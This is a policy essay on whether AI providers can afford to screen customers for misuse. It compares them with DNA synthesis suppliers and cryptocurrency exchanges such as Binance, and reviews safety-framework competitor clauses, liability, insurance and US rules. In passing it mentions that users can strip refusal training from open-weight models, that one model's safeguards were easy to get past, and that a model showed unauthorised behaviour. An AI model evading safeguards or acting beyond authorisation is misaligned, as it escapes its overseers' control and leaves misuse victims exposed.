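RAND estimated the annual net benefits of three types of screening rule in Europe at €193 million for voluntary guidance, €1.1 billion for conditions on research funding and €4.6 billion for a mandate. The ranking is more informative than the amounts, which rest on uncertain guesses about rare disasters. Voluntary guidance does worst largely because customers and misusers can move to sellers that ignore it. Sentinel Bio helped pay for the research.

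### Exchanges that competed without identity checks

Cryptocurrency exchanges let people trade digital currencies for each other or for ordinary money. Criminals use them to launder ransoms and stolen funds, which harms people who never dealt with the exchange. The United States has treated exchanges as money transmitters since 2013, so they must have a programme against money laundering and know who their customers are. In 2019 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, extended its standards to exchanges, but countries adopted and enforced them unevenly.

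American exchanges such as Coinbase asked customers for identity documents. Binance, which opened in 2017, let customers sign up with an email address and withdraw up to two bitcoin a day, worth over $100,000 at spring 2021 prices, without showing identity documents. Binance earned a fee on each trade, including those made by anonymous customers.

Regulators in several countries issued warnings about Binance in the summer of 2021, and that August the exchange announced identity checks for everyone. New customers had to comply at once, but existing customers could keep trading without full checks until May 2022, according to the US Department of Justice, so the anonymous customers did not all have to decide on the same day whether to stay.

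Binance remained the world's largest exchange. By early 2023 it had more than half of spot trading (immediate purchases and sales) on the centralised exchanges tracked by the data company CCData. Its share would probably have been even higher if every anonymous customer had stayed, but it is unclear from these totals how much business it lost to the checks, because other events also affected trading. Cryptocurrency prices rose to a record in November 2021 and then collapsed, which changed trading volumes everywhere, and in July 2022 Binance stopped charging fees on many bitcoin trades.

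Binance's share then fell to about a third by the autumn of 2023. It had ended most of the free trading in March, and two American regulators had sued it. The identity checks had been in place for over a year by then, so they probably didn't cause the sudden drop. As with the AI models on OpenRouter, many customers seem to have responded to price.

In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to violating American laws on money laundering, unlicensed money transmission and sanctions. It agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion and accept outside monitors, and its founder, Changpeng Zhao, resigned. Over the next day, customers withdrew about $1 billion more than they deposited, according to the analytics company Nansen. That was under 2% of the roughly $65 billion in customer assets that Binance held. Binance reported 170 million registered users at the end of 2023 and passed 200 million the following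 June, though some registered users may never trade.

Customers may have stayed because a large exchange has enough buyers and sellers for them to trade quickly without moving the price. A smaller exchange can't easily match that, so it is a poor substitute for someone with a lot to sell, even if it doesn't check identity. Many customers may also have been able to pass the check all along but had never been asked to.

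### Where the criminal money went

Total trading volume is a poor measure of misuse because misusers account for a small part of it, and the reported figures are unreliable. In *Crypto Wash Trading* (2023), Cong, Li, Tang and Yang looked for statistical signs of fake trades on 29 exchanges. They estimated that wash trading, in which a trader is secretly both buyer and seller, averaged over 70% of reported volume on unregulated exchanges. They found no such pattern on the regulated exchanges. Ranking exchanges by reported volume would therefore exaggerate how many real customers preferred the lax ones.

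Payments traced on public blockchains give a better view of crime. Chainalysis, which traces these payments, estimated that criminals sent $2.8 billion in bitcoin to exchanges in 2019, and that just over half went to Binance and Huobi. Both exchanges were lax at the time, but they were also very large, and an exchange with a quarter of all customers would receive about a quarter of the criminal money even if criminals chose exchanges the same way other customers did.

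*How Do Crypto Flows Finance Slavery?* (Griffin and Mei, 2024) comes closer to separating legitimate customers from misusers. Griffin and Mei traced money from scams in which fraudsters befriend people online and persuade them to make fake investments. They found that at least $75.3 billion had gone into suspicious accounts at exchanges, including $15.2 billion from exchanges commonly used by Americans. The money mostly left through Binance, Huobi and OKX, which they describe as large but less transparent. Victims had often bought their cryptocurrency from stricter exchanges than the ones where the criminals cashed out.

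Adverse selection theory predicts this sorting, although size and geography could also explain part of it. Many of the scammers operated from Southeast Asia, where American exchanges did little business.

Identity checks did not stop criminals from moving money through cryptocurrency exchanges. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists reported in 2025 that Binance accounts had received more than $400 million from Huione in the year from July 2024. The US Treasury accused Huione, a Cambodian financial group, of laundering money for criminals. Binance already had identity checks and court-ordered monitors when it received the money. Criminals can pay other people to open accounts, and those people may pass the identity check without knowing what the accounts are for.

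Some trading also moved to services that did not check customers at all. ShapeShift, a company that swapped one cryptocurrency for another, introduced identity checks in 2018. In 2021 it began sending customers' trades through decentralised exchanges, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out trades without a company holding the money. ShapeShift kept its customers' business but stopped requiring the checks, because it had given up the role that made it responsible for them.

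### How AI access compares

AI providers probably bear more of the harm from misuse than DNA companies do, because misuse of their models has already happened and made news. Investigators can sometimes name the model involved, as they did in the espionage campaign that used Claude. But no AI provider has paid a penalty as large as Binance's for its customers' misuse. Binance bore little of the harm for years, then much more once prosecutors acted. An AI host that expects a similar penalty might start screening customers before anyone forces it to, while one that expects to stay obscure would not. President Trump's pardon of Zhao in October 2025 may have made such penalties look less certain.

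Exchanges can absorb the cost of a check most easily. At Binance's standard fee of 0.1%, a customer who trades $3,000 pays enough in fees to cover a $3 check, and active traders do that quickly. The $14.04 review of a DNA customer is expensive for a single small order but not for a laboratory that orders every week. How easily sellers can absorb the cost varies more in AI access than in either of these markets, since a cheap host of an open-weight model may have to sell over 50 times as many tokens as Anthropic to pay for the same check. DNA companies' checks could therefore suit a developer's most expensive models but be unaffordable for a cheap host with many small customers.

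Closed AI models have a further advantage over synthetic DNA, which is nearly the same product whoever makes it. A misuser refused by one DNA supplier loses only time and perhaps money if a careless one sells them the gene. Open-weight models are still months behind the best closed ones, so a closed provider that refuses a customer can withhold something no other seller offers. Exchanges fall in between, since they all sell the same bitcoin but some have more active markets. Binance's experience suggests that customers will accept a check to use a better service. A leading AI developer may be able to rely on this while it stays ahead.

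Governments can find most DNA companies. IFP counts about 200 that make gene-length DNA, and about 70% of them are in the United States, China or the European Union. These companies need factories, and their products have to cross borders. Large exchanges are harder to locate because they can move their headquarters, but they depend on banks and on customers in rich countries. American prosecutors could prosecute Binance, which had no official headquarters, because it served Americans. AI hosts and routers resemble exchanges in that a government could act against their customers, payment systems and rented hardware.

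### When there is no seller

The comparison with DNA synthesis and cryptocurrency exchanges no longer holds once someone has downloaded an open-weight model. A person who wants more DNA has to place another order, which gives a company another chance to notice something suspicious. Someone with stolen cryptocurrency usually has to find a person or business willing to exchange it for ordinary money. But someone who has downloaded a model can keep using it without any further contact with a seller, and even if a government closed every careless host, people would still have the copies they had already downloaded.

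In IFP's model, a misuser hesitates because any DNA company might be screening and might call the police. Someone running an AI model on their own machine knows that no provider is reading the requests, so screening would not deter them even if nine in ten AI providers did it.

Both older markets have something similar to an open-weight model. In DNA synthesis, it is the benchtop synthesiser, a machine that lets a laboratory print DNA itself instead of ordering it from a supplier. The new American policy requires any synthesiser that a funded laboratory buys to refuse jobs that verified software has not authorised. Manufacturers can build that restriction into the hardware, whereas users can remove the training that makes an open-weight model refuse requests. Someone also has to build and ship each synthesiser, while copying a model file costs almost nothing.

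Tornado Cash is a closer match. It is a blockchain program that mixes many people's cryptocurrency so that others can't easily trace it. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on it in August 2022, saying that criminals and North Korean hackers had used it to launder money. In November 2024 an appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, because nobody owned or could change the central parts of the code, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. In August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but the code kept working throughout the sanctions and the prosecution.

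Screening in DNA synthesis could still stop some people who have an unrestricted AI model, because anyone who uses a model to design a dangerous virus has to obtain the genetic material, and a DNA company may refuse to make it. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, write that new laboratory methods and AI agents could make many current checks inadequate unless screeners improve them, and that Sentinel Bio may one day have to give synthesis screening a lower priority. DNA screening can't stop someone who uses a model to break into a computer network, because that person doesn't need to buy any material.

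## Do AI providers lower their safeguards when rivals do?

A provider that loses customers to a rival with looser screening could win some of them back by weakening its own safeguards. Several leading developers have published safety policies that allow this under certain conditions. Their conduct has been mixed. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause dangerous development, and one of its leaders cited competitors' pace. But in November it held back new models because its misuse filters weren't good enough.

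Three economic models help explain why competition could strengthen or weaken safeguards, but none includes customer screening. In all three, safety is a quality of the product that is the same for every user, so no provider refuses anyone and no misuser switches to another provider. Applying the models to screening therefore requires some inference.

### A newcomer with less to lose

Large developers may be under more pressure to be safe than small ones. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) give two reasons in *Safety vs. Performance*: regulators have aimed their strictest requirements at companies that train models with a lot of computing power, and the public is more likely to discover failures in a model that many people use. They ask how much training data a newcomer needs to outperform an established company if the newcomer can get away with more safety violations.

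In their model, each company labels some of its training examples with the most useful answer and the rest with the safest one. The two answers differ, so the safe labels make the product less useful. Each company tries to make its product as useful as possible without committing so many violations that it damages its reputation. The newcomer has a looser limit on violations, so it can use fewer safe labels.

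The newcomer can then win with less data. Even if the established company has unlimited data, a newcomer with no safety limit needs only a finite amount, because extra data can't make up for the usefulness lost because of the safe labels. If the established company's data is limited, the newcomer gains an advantage only once that dataset is fairly large. With a figure estimated from real language models, there is a range in which multiplying the established company's data by 16 multiplies the amount the newcomer needs by only 8. Beyond that range, the amount the newcomer needs stops growing.

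A newcomer with its own safety limit needs far more data as that limit gets closer to its rival's. With the same figure, each halving of the gap multiplies the data needed by about 8 at first, and later by 15 or more.

The companies in this model train simple statistical programs, and customers care only about performance. The established company also can't loosen its own limit in response. The model therefore shows why a large provider might be tempted to lower its safeguards, but not whether it would.

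The newcomer's advantage shrinks as the safe answer and the useful answer become more alike. For screening, this suggests that a provider is most vulnerable to rivals where its safeguards interfere with legitimate work. Fable's original biology blocks would have helped a rival attract biologists, but very little with philosophers, whose questions were not affected.

### When customers pay for safety

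A rival's lower standards would be less of a threat if customers were willing to pay for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* shows how this could happen when one provider sells a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can then pay for further training themselves before they compete for travellers.

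An agency whose chatbot makes fewer costly mistakes can take business from the others, so each agency spends more on safety than would be best for the industry's combined profit. Suppose five agencies offer services that score 0.5 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). By the model's formulas, a small cut in one agency's accident costs is worth 2.3 times as much to that agency as to the whole industry, because part of its gain comes from sales the other agencies lose.

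The provider, by contrast, may spend too little, because its safety training improves every agency's chatbot but it recovers only the share of the benefit that it can negotiate in fees. It invests more in safety when it charges a flat subscription than when it charges by the token, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for their APIs. Fiercer competition among the agencies can reduce total spending on safety, because it leaves them with less profit to invest.

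Competition between providers does less harm in this model. Adding providers lowers fees but doesn't change safety investment, as long as switching is difficult enough for providers to stay in business.

The model covers everyday errors, which become rarer with more training, and leaves out catastrophes. It also assumes that accidents harm the firm using the AI, whereas misuse mostly harms third parties. A travel agency gains almost nothing when its provider turns away a hacker, so it has little reason to pay more for a provider that does. The model therefore helps explain why providers would keep safeguards that stop a chatbot from embarrassing a business, but not why they would keep checks that block misusers.

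### Leaving safety to someone else

A developer may also cut back on safety because another company has to make up for it. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a developer, which builds a general-purpose AI, and a specialist, which adapts it for a particular use. The two share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. Each pays for its own safety work, and every further improvement costs more than the last.

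In their simplest example, the developer and the specialist split the revenue equally. The developer raises safety from 0 to 0.25, and the specialist then raises it to 0.50. Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to ensure that the finished product reaches 0.49. The developer can stop all its safety work, because the specialist would still rather bring the product up to 0.49 alone than lose the business. The developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, the specialist's falls from 0.1875 to about 0.005, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49. A requirement of 0.38 would reduce safety further, to 0.38, because the developer would still earn more by stopping its safety work.

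A stricter rule that covers both companies has the opposite effect. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Each company benefits from the other's safety work, but without a rule neither can be sure the other will do it. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some AI companies ask for regulation.

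The harmful effect of a weak rule depends on the economic model's assumptions about the market. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, a minimum standard for the firms that use an AI model never reduces investment in safety, although a very strict one could drive companies out of the market.

The equivalent in AI access would be a requirement that routers and hosts, but not developers, check their customers. A developer could then relax its own checks and rely on theirs. OpenAI's approval rule for routers could similarly tempt it to relax its checks, since approved routers take over some misuse investigations. But OpenAI chose that rule itself and can withdraw its approval from a router that investigates badly.

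### What the policies allow

Developers that loosen safeguards in response to a rival would usually justify it by arguing that their own safeguards no longer prevent much harm, rather than present it as a way to win customers. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) looked for the argument that misusers can get the same help elsewhere in companies' safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will handle dangerous capabilities. Their study, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, came from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit. By October 2025, 13 organisations had published a framework, and at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to the idea directly or indirectly. xAI had also published one but was not among the six.

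The table summarises four of the policies as Williams and colleagues quoted them.

| Company and version | What a rival must do | What the company may relax | What it must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release or develop a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards | Its safeguards for that capability, if overall risk doesn't rise meaningfully and they stay stricter than the rival's | The change, and information showing that its safeguards are still stricter |
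| Anthropic, May 2025 | Reach a capability threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards, creating a serious risk for the world | The safeguards that the threshold normally requires | The overall risk from AI, including its own models; it must also press the US government to act |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Offer a publicly available model of similar ability with weaker security | Its recommended security levels | Nothing specified |
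| Meta, February 2025 | Nothing specific, but a rival's model may make the same attack possible | Its own model may not count as a critical risk, since it must be essential to the attack | Nothing specified |

These clauses became more common over time. Anthropic's original 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. The company adopted the broader wording in October 2024. OpenAI's first framework had no such clause, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism when the company added one. Google DeepMind moved slightly the other way in September 2025, when it removed a line that made its adoption of the framework's protocols depend on what others did, although it kept the narrower provision on security.

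In May, OpenAI (2026) still called its framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February and has revised it several times since. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

The clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the most conditions, but they may be hard to meet honestly. OpenAI has to know how dangerous a rival's model is and how well the rival protects it. Developers struggle to judge even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed one of the company's thresholds. A rival may also keep some of its safeguards secret, and a company under commercial pressure has an incentive to underestimate them.

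The argument also depends on nearly all the harm moving elsewhere. Williams and colleagues point out that this happens only if misusers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. An amateur may have heard of ChatGPT but not of the most permissive open-weight model. Someone with access to both might use each for the part of a project it does best. Some harms aren't displaced at all. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, the number of people hurt grows with the number of users, whatever other companies do.

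Williams and colleagues warn that a single careless company could lead the rest to lower their safeguards quickly. Standards could also slip gradually if each company made a small reduction that seemed harmless by itself. OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than the rival would keep it from matching the rival's safeguards, but the promise may offer little protection when the rival is very lax. The safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 were easy to get past, so a company could weaken its own a great deal and still be stricter than Z.ai.

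A company that uses such a clause might also be liable for more of the resulting harm, since it could hardly claim that it didn't foresee a risk its own policy addresses. Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough. Each mine's operator can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some places would hold all the operators liable. If courts treated AI providers the same way, a provider couldn't defend itself by arguing that the misuser would have found another model. It would then be liable for a larger share of the harm, so screening would be more likely to pay for itself.

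### What companies have done

The clearest case of a company citing competitors when it loosened its commitments is Anthropic's policy of February 2026. PC Gamer reported that Anthropic had abandoned its promise to pause dangerous AI development. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that some of Anthropic's earlier promises became recommendations for the whole industry. One is that developers of sufficiently capable models should make a strong argument that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. Anthropic says it will try to advance these recommendations but doesn't commit to following them on its own.

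Anthropic kept some commitments that apply whatever its competitors do. It still promises at least its "ASL-3" level of protection, which includes classifiers, for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic gave up a promise about developing models but kept its checks on what customers ask. Part of the reason may be that the classifiers now cost little to run, while a company that stopped development could fall a whole generation behind.

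Competition may have influenced Anthropic's decision to relax its data-retention rule in September, since OpenAI was already testing an alternative. But customers had their own objections to the rule, and Anthropic was building a replacement, so it was not simply copying a rival's lower standard.

OpenAI may have cut back on testing. When OpenAI updated its framework in 2025, The Decoder noted reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4. Shorter reviews help a company launch before its rivals, but they could also result from better tools.

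OpenAI has also delayed a product just after a rival released one. On 28 September 2026 it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier. But OpenAI was worried about unauthorised behaviour by the model, so its decision is only indirect evidence of how it would treat checks on customers.

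Anthropic's announcement of 30 November bears more directly on screening. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the pause will last until Anthropic's systems for detecting and preventing misuse meet a higher standard. The company also delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January and was moving well over 100 people towards security, alignment and monitoring. Amodei called the delays "costly", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

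By November, Anthropic was delaying its own models without waiting for anyone else. This went further than Amodei's offer when he first called for the industry to slow down. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that the only step Anthropic promised to take alone in September was to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Any slowdown at that point depended on agreements with other companies and governments.

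Sceptics doubt that Anthropic gave up much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside Anthropic can check when training would otherwise have started, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to continue. Anthropic had also kept selling new products, releasing Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Its share prospectus, filed in October, had already mentioned a training delay of more than a month and warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Tech Trenches accepts that some delay took place, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences.

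The pause in releases is easier to check than the training delay, since anyone can see whether Anthropic has put a new model on sale. Outsiders still can't tell whether a model was ready or how good the filters have to be. A pause also hurts the business least just after a launch, when the company has a new product to sell. It will hurt more if a rival releases a clearly better model, and Anthropic's response would then be much stronger evidence of how it behaves under competition.

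Anthropic has accepted a longer delay before, when it held back Mythos from February to June. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. But Anthropic has an interest in describing its delays as sacrifices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when this hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't.

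Companies can also copy a rival's stricter practice. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join. Other companies then become more interested in the practice, and he says customers sometimes have a similar effect. Mowshowitz suspects that some recruits praise these practices because they want the job, which could give competitors a false impression. But OpenAI did follow Anthropic in promising to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Mowshowitz adds that the companies haven't given evaluators all the access they promised.

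### Does safety attract business customers?

Williams and colleagues suggest that companies known for safety may earn a "trust premium" that helps them attract customers, business partners and staff. A good safety record could also protect a company's reputation after an accident, and acting early may give it more influence over future regulation. These are plausible reasons for a provider to stay stricter than its rivals, but Williams and colleagues don't measure how large the benefits are.

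The most striking evidence comes from Anthropic's dispute with the US military in early 2026 over its refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Tech Trenches' *I Was Wrong About Anthropic* reports that Claude then became the most popular app in the App Store and that ChatGPT uninstalls rose by 295%. These users were mostly consumers, who can switch apps easily. They were reacting to a public argument about war and surveillance, and may have known nothing about how either company screens its customers.

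Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job*, wrote that the dispute could also have devastated Anthropic's finances, because the government was threatening to designate the company a supply chain risk. A senior defence official said he didn't want the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin to design weapons with Claude. A provider known for refusing certain uses can therefore attract some customers and lose others.

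Anthropic's revenue kept growing regardless. Tech Trenches puts it at an annual rate of $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $30 billion by April 2026. So a company can take a public stand on safety and still do very well, though the stand may not have caused the growth. Many programmers paid for Claude because they thought it was the best tool for their work.

Investors' reactions are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning news of the training delay spread, but the company was joining stock indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy its shares whatever they thought of the delay.

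Better evidence would be a business paying more, or staying longer, because its provider turned misusers away. The closest thing to a test was Anthropic's data-retention rule, which put off some banks and law firms, the kind of customers most likely to want a careful supplier. They may well value a provider's reputation for safety, but they objected to a safeguard that required them to hand over their data.

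## What would allow costly screening to survive?

A provider loses money by screening if the check, the friction and the wrongful refusals cost more than the harm it avoids paying for. In the invented example with 1,000 applicants and 10 misusers, those costs come to $1.70 per applicant, and each check prevents $18 of harm on average. The provider therefore has to bear about 9.4% of the cost of the harm for screening to break even.

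Governments and companies could change that result in five ways. Liability could make providers bear more of the harm, and a law could stop rivals from skipping the check. Providers could also share information about the people they refuse, accept a common proof of identity, or check only the customers who want dangerous capabilities. The percentages in the table depend on the example's invented numbers, so the differences between rows are more informative than the percentages themselves.

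| Remedy | What it changes | Share of harm at which a check pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 9.4% |
| Liability | The provider's share of harm | 9.4%, but more providers reach it |
| A legal duty on every provider | Rivals' freedom to skip the check | No minimum, if the government enforces the duty |
| Sharing refusals | What a provider knows about applicants refused elsewhere | 0.3% for those applicants |
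| One credential used at five providers | The cost and friction of each check | 2.8% |
| Checking only users of the full model | The share of misusers among those checked | 0.6% |

### Making providers pay for the harm

Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. A victim of misuse would mostly have to rely on negligence law, which varies by state. In general, a company owes damages for a stranger's crime only if it had a duty to guard against the crime and could have foreseen it. A hospital that sued the provider whose model helped a ransomware gang would have to prove both, and also that the model's help made a difference.

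The Supreme Court made a related claim harder in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack argued that social media companies had aided the group by letting it use their services. The court ruled unanimously that offering a widely available service to everyone, including terrorists, was not enough to make the companies liable. The case concerned a federal terrorism law, so it doesn't settle negligence claims against AI providers. Courts also haven't settled whether Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, covers text that a model writes.

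*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes AI lawsuits that include claims of wrongful death and of practising law without a licence. These claims concern a model's own behaviour rather than a customer's crime against somebody else. California's 2025 law on frontier models allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its safety and reporting duties, but doesn't require the developer to compensate victims of misuse.

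The federal government may use existing law more aggressively. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that a new White House task force is considering how liability laws could hold AI companies accountable. The Federal Trade Commission has also begun investigating several leading companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices.

European law gives some victims a clearer route to compensation. A revised Product Liability Directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A company can be liable if its defective product injures someone, damages their private property or destroys their private data, even if the company wasn't careless. It owes the victim the same amount even if a third party also contributed to the damage.

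The directive has large gaps on misuse. The victim must show that the model was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and no court has decided whether a model that helps a hacker is defective. Only individuals can claim, so a patient injured after an attack on a hospital might recover money but the hospital could not. Open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, though the exemption probably wouldn't protect a company that charges to host an open-weight model. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, but they don't go to victims.

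Greater liability could also widen the gap between careful and careless providers. A large developer would pay for more of the harm from its models, while an obscure host might still pay for almost none because it has little money or operates in a country where the victim can't sue. A government could respond by requiring every provider to carry a minimum amount of insurance before selling access to a dangerous model. The host would then have to pay a premium even if it had no assets to lose.

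### What insurers cover and exclude

Insurers are not ready to sell that kind of cover. Trout and colleagues, who include people who work for insurers and AI developers, report that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 came from older policies that never mention AI. Insurers had collected no premium for the added risk. An American industry body wrote standard clauses, effective from January 2026, that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Large insurers also filed their own exclusions, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such forms.

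A few specialist insurers sell policies that cover AI failures such as false answers, leaked data and copyright infringement, with limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues consider these limits 10 to 100 times too low for the largest business deployments. They also urge insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by faults in the underlying model, because three developers supply over 80% of deployments and one fault could produce thousands of claims at once.

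Criminal misuse is even harder to insure. Trout and colleagues expect insurers will always struggle to control or price it, and write that "insurance cannot replace law enforcement". One difficulty is that insurance can change how criminals behave. For example, an extortionist may demand more from an insured victim.

Even if insurers covered misuse, the cover could weaken screening. Suppose the provider in the example bears 10% of the harm and buys a policy that pays its entire share. If the premium is the same whether or not the provider screens, each check no longer saves it $1.80, and it has no financial reason to keep screening. The incentive returns only if the insurer charges less to providers that screen well. A uniform premium would also attract the most careless providers, so the insurer would face adverse selection too.

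Insurers have overcome a similar problem before. In 1894 they helped found Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical equipment for fire hazards. Its mark became a condition for getting insurance, and building codes later required certified equipment. Trout and colleagues want AI insurers to price policies using audits and repeated attempts to break a system's safeguards. An insurer could similarly test a provider's customer checks by sending applicants with false documents. But unlike fire insurers, who could count fires, an AI insurer would rarely learn which refusals had prevented an attack.

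Private insurance can't cover the largest disasters. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could absorb losses in the low tens of billions of dollars, and suggest government support beyond that, along with a mutual fund owned by the leading developers. The fund would make each developer pay for the others' disasters, which should give each a reason to care how well the others screen.

### Requiring every provider to check

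Unlike liability, a legal duty can sustain screening even when a provider bears almost none of the harm. In the example, if the provider bears 2% of the harm, skipping the check is worth $1.34 per applicant, or $1,340 for 1,000 applicants, including what customers would pay to avoid the check. If a provider that skips the check has a one in ten chance of being caught, a fine of more than $13,400 removes that advantage. An honest provider then no longer has to worry about a cheaper rival, as long as the same inspectors enforce the same law against that rival.

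President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created no such duty. It directs agencies to test models' hacking abilities with secret benchmarks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and to choose those partners together with officials. The order explicitly rules out using this process as a mandatory licence. It also directs prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, which could deter some misusers without any screening.

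The limits soon looked less voluntary. Two people quoted in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) said that by July officials were dictating which companies could use the newest models, though a White House official denied that the government approved releases. The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the arrangement "voluntary" in name only. In mid-October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the public still didn't know which models the framework covered.

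In public, the administration chose a lighter approach. On 29 September six AI companies signed a one-page accord at the White House, promising internal monitoring, outside audits and a board committee to review the results, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Baker Botts reported that President Trump called it "morally binding".

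None of this removes competition from providers that don't screen. The order covers early access to new models from participating developers. It doesn't specify whom a provider must refuse after the general release, and it doesn't bind companies that host GLM-5.3. If anything, the access regime has made the strongest American models harder to get without restricting their open-weight competitors. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned in June that such limits could help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad.

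Critics also object to how much discretion officials have. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June order against Fable arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that a member of the White House task force has since said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that didn't cooperate. Providers can't plan their screening around unpublished rules. A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal would answer much of this objection, but Congress would have to pass it.

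Foreign customers have particular reason to worry. The Brennan Center (2026) called the June action a chaotic ban on foreigners. Nationality is as crude a sign of misuse as ownership, so a law aimed at misuse could instead require every customer to provide evidence of identity and purpose. Some governments will still exclude foreigners for strategic reasons, however good the screening is.

A common duty could also protect large companies from competition. If compliance costs every provider $500,000 a year, a provider with 10 million customers pays 5 cents per customer, while one with 10,000 customers pays $50. When the June order appeared, ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) warned that even a voluntary review could become gatekeeping that favours established companies. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission has similarly warned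 against companies using safety concerns to obtain rules that act as a "moat".

Exempting small providers from screening would spare them the cost, but it would also recreate the rival that doesn't screen its customers. It would be better to let small providers buy checks from a shared service, so that most of their screening costs rise with the number of customers. This would reduce the burden on them, though they would still have to pay for legal advice and staff.

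### Checks on who rents the chips

A government could instead require the companies that rent out computing power to screen customers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models capable of aiding cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without finalising the rule, and President Trump revoked the order behind the AI reporting requirement in January 2025. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes checks on buyers of computing power in a more ambitious plan to let governments pause dangerous training worldwide.

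The Commerce Department already restricted exports of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but they could rent the same chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 imposes know-your-customer checks to limit such rentals. Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send chips to a data centre if it knows the data centre will give companies based in China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

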